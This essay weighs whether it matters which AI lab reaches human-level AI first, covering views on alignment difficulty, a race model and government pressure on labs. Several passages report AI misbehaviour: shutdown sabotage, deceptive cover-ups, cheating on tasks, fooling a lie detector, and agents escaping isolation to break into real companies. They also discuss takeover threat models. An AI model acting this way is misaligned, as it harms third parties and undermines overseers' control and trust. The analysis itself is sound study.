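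If the choice isn't random, which lab stays open matters far more. With Lab A alone, the chance is 73%, which two labs can match only if protection is perfect or rescue is possible. With Lab B alone, it is 27%, and adding Lab A as a likely leader would improve it greatly. A government that merged its country's AI projects would be making this choice, and it might replace the people in charge with less careful ones.

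Supporters of having several labs also argue that one responsible lab can change how the others behave, by demonstrating dangers or showing that precautions are practical. If only one of today's five leading labs existed, nobody could be sure it would do either. But one supporter accepted that having several labs could become a disadvantage once AI was superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. The same person thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

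## Views on which the leading lab makes little difference

The order in which labs build human-level AI can affect the risk of takeover only if some labs are more likely than others to build a safe system, and if being first lets a lab do something useful with its lead. Many people doubt one or the other. Some think every lab will fail to align very capable AI, while others think every serious lab will succeed. Others expect competition and governments to make any leader behave in much the same way, or think no lab will ever be first in any meaningful sense. These views conflict, but a person torn between them may still conclude that the order matters little.

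### No lab can succeed

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing against the race to superintelligence. The book's online supplement includes *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a reply to people who want the "good guys" to have the lead.

The reply has three premises. Present methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. People usually solve problems of this kind by trial and error, but with superintelligence the first attempt must succeed. AI engineers understand their systems far too poorly to manage that. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who had a well-understood machine and careful safety manuals, and caused a catastrophe by neglecting the manuals. AI engineers have no such manual. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "The AI’s preferences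 aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest," and conclude that good intentions and careful habits change nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about error, since engineers have often managed without much theory when they could recover from failure. A lab can safely test a system only while the system is unable to take over, but it needs to know how the system will behave once it can. Some supporters of this view compare such testing to letting a future dictator run a town. The townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. To predict what the system would do, a lab would need a theory of how it thinks, and the theory would have to be right the first time anyone relied on it.

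These premises support the claim that every lab's chance of success is low, but they give much less support to the claim that the chances are equal. Besides having better intentions, Lab A runs more tests, spends longer looking for the cause of a fault and is more willing to stop. The Chernobyl comparison even suggests that care matters a great deal once people have a manual. Care is useless only if engineers know nothing that helps, and the experiments on blackmail and reward hacking suggest that they know something, at least about systems less capable than themselves.

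If both labs' chances of success are low enough, they are also nearly equal, because both labs are on the flat bottom of the logistic curve. But only someone very confident that the chances are that low can ignore the other possibilities. Suppose someone is 90% sure that alignment is hopeless and gives the other 10% to the middling case, where Lab A's chance of success was 46 points higher than Lab B's. On average, Lab A is then still 4.6 points more likely to succeed. At 99% confidence, the difference is less than half a point. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give engineers "almost no chance of success", are close to that level of confidence.

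Karnofsky, who is very uncertain how hard it will be to align human-level AI, gives the other possibilities more weight. In *Success without dignity*, he describes steps that "could work" and admits that readers can easily name ways they could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares would want a reason to expect success before anyone tried such steps. Karnofsky thinks a method with known weaknesses can still be worth using, and a careful lab would use more of these methods than a careless one.

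Yudkowsky and Soares write about superintelligence, while Karnofsky writes about the human-level systems that come before it. Jan Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. He says they need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. If people could eventually have solved the problem, he argues, so could such a system.

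A pessimist can grant that a careful lab would build human-level AI first and still expect disaster a few generations of AI later. The understanding that helps researchers align an AI may also help them make it more powerful, and they may use it for that sooner. One reader of Leike's essay commented that human science corrects its errors partly because separate groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, spread through more small judgements than anyone could check, such as which results to plot and which patterns to report.

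Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about alignment, labs might differ in whether they would stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt is possible, and that the main obstacle is that world leaders don't recognise the danger. A leading lab that stopped and explained why would presumably do more to convince those leaders than one that pressed on, though a lab doesn't need to be first to warn a government.

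### Any serious lab will succeed

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, is at the other extreme. He told Transformer that he left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default*, he writes that he is fairly but not completely convinced that the tools labs already have will be enough.

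Garriga-Alonso's case begins with pretraining, in which language models absorb a great deal about good and bad conduct from human writing. In 2019 prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values, because the best-known systems then learned by trial and error in simulated games. Garriga-Alonso thinks modest further training moves language models towards good conduct, and that each aligned model can help to supervise the next. He also expects people to survive their mistakes and learn from them. Powerful models are expensive and progress has been smooth, so he doesn't think any new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

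Garriga-Alonso sees models following their developers' intentions better as training increases, whereas the traditional theory predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would give AI goals people didn't want. In a test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader traded on an illegal tip and covered this up. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso infers that the model had been guessing what its managers wanted. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, although they never updated the detector and the model might have learned to fool it.

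Leike has better evidence for the comparison between labs. In early 2025 he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. By the end of the year he thought the memo had been too pessimistic. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI agent put a model in tempting situations while another judges what it does. On this measure its models improved twice within six months. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5. If companies with different reputations reach similar results within weeks of each other, any difference in their attentiveness can't have affected those results much.

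Leike doesn't conclude that AI will become aligned without deliberate work. He calls the measure very imperfect and says he can't tell how far test awareness affects other companies' scores. His team also spent much of 2025 on how to supervise work whose quality is hard to judge, and made little progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large alignment teams, so a tie between them is no evidence about a company without one.

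Readers of Garriga-Alonso's post challenged his description of current models. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received convincing fake ones, then more fakes when he insisted on real quotations. Another cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when instructed to report the problem instead. Garriga-Alonso attributed most such cases to a lack of ability that better models would overcome, though he accepted that inventing quotations is dishonest.

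A deeper objection is that today's models may not be capable enough for the danger to appear. A chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it can distinguish them from bad ones, and then it does so reliably. AI might likewise begin to seek power only when it plans well enough for power to be useful. Garriga-Alonso answered that a chess program that could talk would constantly talk about winning, whereas language models were trained on text that includes the argument for seeking power and don't write about acting on it. This is reasonable evidence about current models, but it will become weaker if later ones learn to leave such plans out of their written reasoning.

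The discussion also included evidence that developers get different results. Garriga-Alonso looked through a study of whether models resist shutdown. In one version of the test, xAI's Grok 4 sabotaged it nearly every time, while other models did so in about 40% of runs or never. He agreed that this was meaningful resistance, and that alignment would be hard if labs had to deal with every such case separately.

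The break-ins of summer 2026 were a harder test of the optimistic view. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and, according to Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies during tests. In one of them, the model identified the target as real and stopped.

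In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) argues for optimism despite these incidents. He compares them to crash tests on cars without seat belts, airbags or automatic brakes, because most of the worrying incidents involved models with some of their safeguards removed. He adds that the dangers of new technologies usually become clear quickly, as when cars and aeroplanes killed people soon after their invention. The crash-test comparison is only partly convincing, because missing safeguards explain why an incident did more harm but not why the model went beyond its test. Mowshowitz counts the attempt itself as the failure, since a well-aligned model should recognise a real target and alert the company.

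A model can also behave well almost always and still be dangerous. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would want after long reflection, he would probably pick Claude. But he is still very worried about later models.

In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives probabilities for a similar position. He is about 90% sure that AI now does roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he gives an 80% chance that this will still be true of early superintelligence, or 72% overall. He still believes the remaining cases could carry more than a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to him, disagreed and expected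 most of the danger to come from AI that consistently has large unintended goals. Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about current AI would also be true of human slaves. They did most of what their owners ordered, but this is little evidence of what they would have done with a real chance of freedom.

If rare failures are dangerous, a careful lab and a careless one could both build systems that nearly always behave well, yet pose very different risks. Suppose Lab A's system fails seriously in one task out of ten million and Lab B's in one out of 100,000. At a billion tasks a day, Lab A's system would have 100 serious failures daily and Lab B's would have 10,000. Customers might not notice the difference in ordinary use. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk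 people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", which contradicts both the view that effort is hopeless and the view that more is unnecessary.

Garriga-Alonso credits Anthropic's researchers with much of the progress on alignment, and thinks the world would be in terrible shape if everyone working on it quit. His view therefore implies that it matters little which of the most serious labs is first, but it could still matter a lot whether a lab with hardly any alignment staff beats them. In January 2026, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. A lab careful enough to halve the remaining risk would lower it by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, which is much less than under his old estimate but would still save a great many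 lives in expectation.

### Circumstances decide

On another view, care does improve the odds of a good outcome, but leading a race forces every lab to take about the same amount of it. A lab that slows down loses customers and staff, and investors can replace a chief executive who accepts such losses. Governments also make demands. If these pressures are strong and affect every leading lab equally, a lab's concern for alignment has little effect on how it behaves in the lead.

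A reader of Leike's essay compared AI companies to George the chemist, an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George opposes chemical weapons but knows that if he turns down a job developing them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. The reader thought the companies likewise couldn't avoid racing ahead. The labs have weakened their pledges to pause, which fits this account.

Pressures that make labs more alike reduce the benefit of the more careful lab building human-level AI first. In the middling case, Lab A had a care level of 2 and Lab B had a care level of 0, and their chances of success were 73% and 27%. Suppose instead that each lab's own character determines only a quarter of its behaviour, and that pressures common to both labs, which favour a care level of 1, determine the rest. The labs' care levels become 1.25 and 0.75, and their chances of success become 56% and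 44%, which reduces the gap from 46 percentage points to 12.

In 2026 the American government showed that a state can decide who gets access to a lab's model. Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability, but the White House refused and Anthropic complied, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies could share their most advanced models with the government before release, but the order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

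Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported the company. An unnamed White House official said the controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them.

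Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

The government pressured OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats OpenAI's next release as showing whether the government had singled Anthropic out. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in name, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that the government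 still hadn't published its framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

This is strong evidence that a state can override a lab's decisions about deployment. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the government was worried about people using the models to hack, and it controlled who could use them rather than how Anthropic trained them. Anthropic still had both models. A misaligned system might escape before anyone asks for permission to release it, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were not intended for release. How closely a lab watches its unreleased models still depends on its own habits.

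Anthropic and OpenAI also reacted differently to the same government. Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms on which the Pentagon could use its AI on classified systems. The government acted against it, and OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. A supporter of the view that circumstances determine the outcome could answer that Anthropic was punished for resisting, and that the next company will have learned not to resist.

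Case-by-case control can even make it matter more which company leads. Officials who treated every company alike would reduce the differences between them. But the Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested. The president's preferred company would then lead, and it might not be the careful one.

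### There is no decisive first

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the idea that one lab's reaching a certain level of ability would decide very much. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out their general position. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt and shape AI as they did electricity and the internet, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species. They don't mean that AI is unimportant. In a later essay, which they list among their most important in *At a glance*, they deny that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

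In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. Narayanan said in an interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expected the effects to arrive over decades, not months or years.

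Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Alignment is then only one of several defences, because a careful company can't control what other people do with other models. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They don't discuss a contest between two labs, but their view implies that if effects come slowly and many organisations have similar models, a few months' lead gives a lab little power to protect or harm the world.

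AI that automates AI research could make it matter more which lab leads, and Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. OpenAI's reports of rapid improvement don't necessarily contradict this, since an agent can finish many well-defined tasks of a few hours and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials with better models. If reviewers begin to accept the papers, the argument that being first won't be decisive will lose an important part of its support.

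Their critics expect events to move too fast for institutions to matter so much. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, which accompanied *AI 2040* in July 2026, describes how the world could go from basically normal to controlled by superintelligence in a year or two. Kapoor and colleagues object that such forecasts depend on simply assuming that superintelligence is all-powerful and will overcome every obstacle.

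Some obstacles that slow the spread of new technology wouldn't slow a takeover. A company with a new drug waits for clinical trials because it needs permission to sell the drug, but a misaligned system wouldn't apply for permission. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without Hugging Face adopting anything. AI research inside a lab also needs little cooperation from the rest of society until it runs short of chips or electricity. To keep control, though, a system would still need people or robots to run power stations and factories, and these are much harder to acquire quickly. Institutions and physical limits may therefore give people time to respond to a takeover without preventing one from starting.

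Slow adoption could also help whoever is early. Businesses that build their work around one company's AI may find it hard to switch, a danger discussed in a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur. If hospitals and ministries spend ten years adapting to the first good system, its faults could last a long time even if it never had a decisive advantage.

### Whom an aligned system obeys

Some people think it matters a great deal which lab leads, but for a reason that has little to do with misalignment. An aligned system will carry out its developers' or users' bad intentions as well as their good ones, unless someone has trained it to refuse. If one company has the most powerful system and a few people control it, they could use it to take power. They might not need many human supporters, since copies of the system could do the work of officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse.

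People who are optimistic about alignment share this worry. Garriga-Alonso lists making sure that nobody becomes "God-Emperor Forever" among the problems to work on next. Leike thinks it is easy to make Claude behave well, but admits in a footnote that it would also be pretty easy to make an evil version that was just as intelligent. Alexander thinks that on the present course, either the world will be destroyed or a small group that controls the technology will rule permanently.

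This danger grows as alignment gets easier. Suppose that a misaligned system always ends in disaster, and that an aligned one ends well unless the people in charge abuse it. Lab A is more careful about alignment but badly governed, with a 30% chance of abuse. Lab B is less careful but has better checks on its leaders, with a 10% chance of abuse. In the middling case, where the labs' chances of alignment are 73% and 27%, the chance of a good outcome is 51% with Lab A and 24% with Lab B. If alignment is easy and both labs almost certainly achieve it, the chances are 70% with Lab A and 88% with Lab B. A person who thinks any serious lab will solve alignment should therefore care less about a lab's alignment team and more about who can give its systems orders.

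Attention to alignment and good governance may go together, since both require leaders to accept limits. But they can also conflict, because leaders who believe that careless rivals will destroy the world have an unusually strong excuse for taking power over them. That excuse will seem better the more seriously the leaders take misalignment.

A lab could train its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Garriga-Alonso says that Claude 3 Opus resists attempts to make it harmful, which would be useful if the attempt came from a corrupt executive. But a system that resists its owners when it thinks they are wrong may also resist when they are correcting a real mistake. In *AI 2040*'s Plan A, people give AI the final say over nuclear weapons so that it can refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup, but they do so only around 2040, after years of work to establish that it is fully aligned.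 Before then, refusal is an incomplete safeguard because anyone who can retrain the model can remove it, so a lab also has to make sure that no single person can secretly retrain it.

Good rules inside a company give limited protection if a government can take over its decisions. The Center for American Progress thinks the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to any president having sole control. It points out that, under an unpublished framework, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It wants Congress to require disclosure of such restrictions, let courts review them and perhaps give itself the power to override them.

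## Whether to help the careful lab get there first

Someone can believe the world would be safer if Lab A, the more careful lab, got there first and still lack a good reason to help it win. Working there, investing in it or arguing for laws that favour it could speed it up, and its rivals may then speed up too.

The argument for helping Lab A requires three more premises. The first is that people can tell which lab is the careful one. The second is that their help won't cancel the benefit by speeding up the race or making other labs careless. The third is that the same money, staff and political effort wouldn't do more good elsewhere, such as in regulation.

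An example with invented numbers shows how demanding these premises are. Suppose having Lab A first lowers the risk of takeover by six percentage points, as in some of the earlier examples, and a large campaign of support raises its chance of being first from 50% to 60%. The campaign then lowers the risk by 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 points. If it also makes the whole field hurry, and this adds one point of risk whoever wins, the campaign raises the risk overall. If supporters have only a 70% chance of picking the right lab, the expected benefit falls to 0.24 points (0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6), while hurrying still adds one point of risk.

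The same people could instead campaign for a law that brings Lab B up to Lab A's standard. Since Lab B has an even chance of being first, the law would lower the risk by three points. If the law had a one-in-five chance of passing because of their campaign, that campaign would lower the expected risk as much as the one for Lab A.

### A model of the race

Competition can make labs less careful even if they all want to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this happens. Each team has an AI-building capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

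Suppose Lab A has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while Lab B has a capability of 0.9 and chooses 0.2. Lab A scores 0.6 and Lab B scores 0.7, so Lab B wins and the chance of disaster is 80%. Lab A could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.7, which would lower the chance of disaster to just over 30%. That looks better than letting Lab B win, and careful labs use the same reasoning when they compromise on safety to stay ahead.

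But Lab B may respond by taking no precautions, which raises its score to 0.9. Lab A must then lower its safety level below 0.5 to win, and the chance of disaster is a little over 50%. If Lab A had never entered the race, Lab B could have chosen total safety and still been first. Lab A's presence could therefore have raised the risk from zero to more than 50%, even though Lab A was always the more careful lab.

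How much the labs skimp on safety depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. This means a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then solve for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

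If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Lab A's margin is 0.5, so at an enmity of 1 it chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, Lab A can choose total safety and still win. Lab B would have to set its own safety level below 0.5 to beat it, and would then have less than a 50% chance of a success worth 1. Lab B does at least as well by letting Lab A succeed, which it values at 0.5.

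The teams may also know less than this. The following table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the model's formulas, when the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
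| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility between them make disaster more likely. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, dropping a precaution improves its chance of winning only slightly, so it has less reason to do so.

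However, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. If capabilities range from 0 to 6, so that skill matters much more than risk-taking, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Knowing each other's capabilities can also lower the chance of disaster if skill matters little. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and the same enmity, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

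Leading labs publish benchmark scores for the models they release, so they are closer to full knowledge of one another's capabilities than to none. They also have similar capabilities, and in the model a small lead results in a low level of safety.

### When support makes the race worse

If everyone's capability is known, supporting Lab A can help or harm, depending on how its capability compares with Lab B's. If enmity is 1 and Lab A leads by 1.4 to 0.9, raising Lab A to 1.7 widens its lead from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%. If Lab B leads by 1.4 to 0.9 instead, raising Lab A to 1.3 narrows the gap to 0.1 and increases the chance of disaster from 50% to 90%. Lab A would have to reach 1.9 just to bring the risk back to 50%. In this model, the worst thing a trailing lab's supporters could do is therefore to help it catch up without pulling ahead, and they seldom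 know in advance how far their support will take it.

The model leaves out much of what Karnofsky's argument depends on. Its teams all want the same things and agree about the danger, so none is by nature more attentive than another. Every precaution in the model also slows a team down, whereas some basic measures, such as Anthropic's advice data, barely do. The model therefore doesn't cover ways to make a lab safer without narrowing anyone's lead, such as finding an alignment method that takes little extra time or making the lab's models harder to steal.

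The lesson of the example also depends on what Lab B would do alone. It could choose total safety, but a company that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to. If Lab B would take no precautions, Lab A's withdrawal would make disaster certain, while staying in and winning would give the world nearly an even chance of avoiding it. With these numbers, Lab A does good by racing if Lab B alone would choose a safety level below about 0.5, and harm if it would choose a higher one.

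### Karnofsky's careful lab

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky imagines a lab that is at least moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its peers. Such a lab could earn a lot of money and spend some of it on alignment research. It could also work out good ways to run and secure an AI company, which others could copy more easily than invent. People worried about alignment could gain experience and credibility there before moving to governments or other companies.

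The lab doesn't have to be first to provide these benefits. Only the largest benefit Karnofsky mentions, a lead of several months that the lab could use for automated alignment research, requires it to be first. So most of his reasons for having a careful lab in the race don't support helping it win.

Karnofsky thought such a lab could avoid speeding up the field much by never releasing anything more advanced than other labs had, and could still make large profits. He was describing a company that follows close behind the leaders. Anthropic has since moved to the front, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the race.

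One of Karnofsky's critics thought the damage had begun much earlier, and guessed in 2023 that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a rival. Karnofsky had worried about this effect in mid-2022, but he thought that once ChatGPT was out, one more competitor would add little to the excitement. He also doubted that releasing a product some months early brings human-level AI forward by the same amount, since without the early release, research would still have continued and policymakers would have noticed AI later. He remained ambivalent about the whole idea.

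Three to five months is longer than the seven weeks for which a typical model has recently held the top score. If the critic was right, Anthropic may have hurried the field by more time than it could gain by leading. But an extra month in 2023 may have helped alignment research less than an extra month just before human-level AI would. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. Amodei's company benefits from this argument because it is accused of hurrying the field, but the argument is plausible for research on deception. It is less plausible for laws and public debate, which needed the time regardless of what the models could do.

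Karnofsky's largest reservation was about trust. A lab can do almost unlimited harm, so anyone who helps one stay in the race has to judge its leaders well, and he saw no reliable way for outsiders to do that. He did think the common view in 2023 of which labs were relatively good was informative and not wildly wrong. The grades in the *AI Safety Index* give this some support for distinguishing the top companies from the bottom ones, but much less for distinguishing Anthropic from OpenAI.

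### Whether rivals would slow down if it left

In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, responded to people who think it is inherently wrong to work for a company racing to build AI. As he describes them, these critics see the race as something like littering. In their view, every company would prefer a slower race but goes fast because the others do, and anyone who joins in is part of the problem.

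Karnofsky thinks this picture explains almost nothing about AI, because too many of the companies don't want to slow down. Some of their leaders don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them for the chance of enormous success. He says these companies would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work on the most capable models.

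He then considers a stronger case, in which everyone who shares his concerns stays away from AI companies. He expects this would slow progress only slightly, mostly by reducing the number of people working on capability. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but thinks the absence of all these people would do harm on balance.

In the race model's terms, Karnofsky expects Lab B to choose a low level of safety whether or not Lab A is there. If so, Lab A does little good by withdrawing. But Lab A could stay in the race and deliberately follow, so this doesn't show that it should try to be first. In the interview, Karnofsky names three things that a company can do only if it is competitive. It can develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, try out policies that regulators might later require, and learn what the most capable models can do. A company in second or third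 place could do all three.

Karnofsky also has a strong interest in the conclusion that people should work at Anthropic. That conclusion rests on a factual claim about how other companies behave, which is easier to check, and their actions in 2026 support it only in part. OpenAI stopped some of its largest training runs for safety reasons, which a company indifferent to the danger would be unlikely to do. But it stopped them after its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, not because a rival had eased the competitive pressure.

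### Competition and caution

Before he wrote the *Playbook*, Karnofsky distinguished two ways of thinking about the arrival of powerful AI: the "competition" frame, in which it matters most who develops it, and the "caution" frame, in which it matters most that developers coordinate so that nobody feels forced to hurry. He thought people gave the competition frame too much weight.

The two frames often lead to opposite actions. Someone who thinks the right company must win will want it to move fast, keep its methods secret and treat rivals as opponents, while someone who thinks the developers must cooperate will want them all to move slowly, share safety methods and build trust. A person may reasonably hold both views to some degree, but a company can't fully act on both. A lab that has spent years presenting its rivals as a danger to the world will have trouble persuading them to sign an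 agreement with it.

The claim that it matters which lab is first belongs to the competition frame, but the main reason for it comes from the caution frame, since Lab A deserves to be first only because it is more cautious. Helping Lab A defeats its own purpose if it makes every lab less cautious.

Three of the four kinds of work in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* don't involve choosing a lab: alignment research, better security, and standards with monitoring. For standards, the *Playbook* outlines a possible voluntary rule. If a model seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, the lab may not deploy it, or train a much larger one, without strong evidence that it is aligned and secure. Once several leading labs signed up, the others would have more trouble attracting staff and customers. The rule would have loopholes, but it would give every lab a reason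 to invest in alignment, and a government might later make it law.

Such a rule may slow the labs that follow it and let a careless one overtake them, so standards can conflict with helping the careful lab win. Karnofsky considered this danger serious, but he hoped that trouble hiring and selling would slow the careless lab too. In the 2025 interview, he said he saw no way to get the risk really low unless government policy played an important part. If so, even a careful lab that wins can't make the world safe by itself.

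It is also unclear how much extra effort at one company would achieve. Two researchers who worked through Karnofsky's story of an imagined company, Magma, guessed how much doubling the effort to reduce AI risk would change that risk. One guessed 3% of its existing level, and the other 0.4%. Since they put the chance of catastrophe at 75% and 44% respectively, those changes come to about 2 and 0.2 percentage points. The scenario is invented, and many people expect effort to matter more. But if these guesses are even roughly right, a modest difference in care justifies only a small risk of making the race worse.

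### Every lab as the careful one

A reader of another of Karnofsky's essays feared that every AI company would cast itself as the careful one and use this to justify more work on capability. Karnofsky agreed this was a concern. The reader also doubted that even a sincere lab would know when to stop racing and turn to safety. Karnofsky thought that people who constantly think about the risks should in theory be able to decide reasonably, but that labs needed to do a lot of work in advance to make a pause likely.

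Anthropic's origin shows how easily people who set out to be more careful can add another competitor to the race, even if they were right about the lab they left. Its founders came from OpenAI, which Amodei left after disagreements over its direction and approach to safety, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Jacob Coxon has since left Anthropic over that race.

If supporters disagree about which lab is careful, their efforts cancel out. Suppose each of five labs persuades a different fifth of the people worried about AI that it is the careful one, and all five gain equally from this support. All five move faster, but none becomes more likely to be first. In the earlier calculation, the benefit is then zero, while the harm from hurrying remains.

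The critic who thought Anthropic had sped up the field also argued that a careful lab has to give up its principles to compete. It needs investors and skilled staff, and can't easily attract them while arguing loudly that companies should stop until they can prove their systems safe. The critic concluded that such a lab would come to oppose any regulation that substantially slowed progress, even if it supported milder rules. The lab would then also make the better option, stricter regulation, less likely.

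Karnofsky replied that a rule affecting every company doesn't have to hurt any one of them, and that large companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed them down. The critic thought no rule could affect them all equally without drastic controls, because smaller companies would use the slowdown to catch up.

Both predictions have partly come true. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and critics accuse it of trying to weaken AI bills. But seven months later its chief executive called for a slower pace, and by November he had proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development. Critics can point out that he did so only when Anthropic was in the lead and had the most to gain from keeping the labs' ranking unchanged.

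### The statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives told the public not to trust the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. They object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic isn't a safe AI company and urge people to reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

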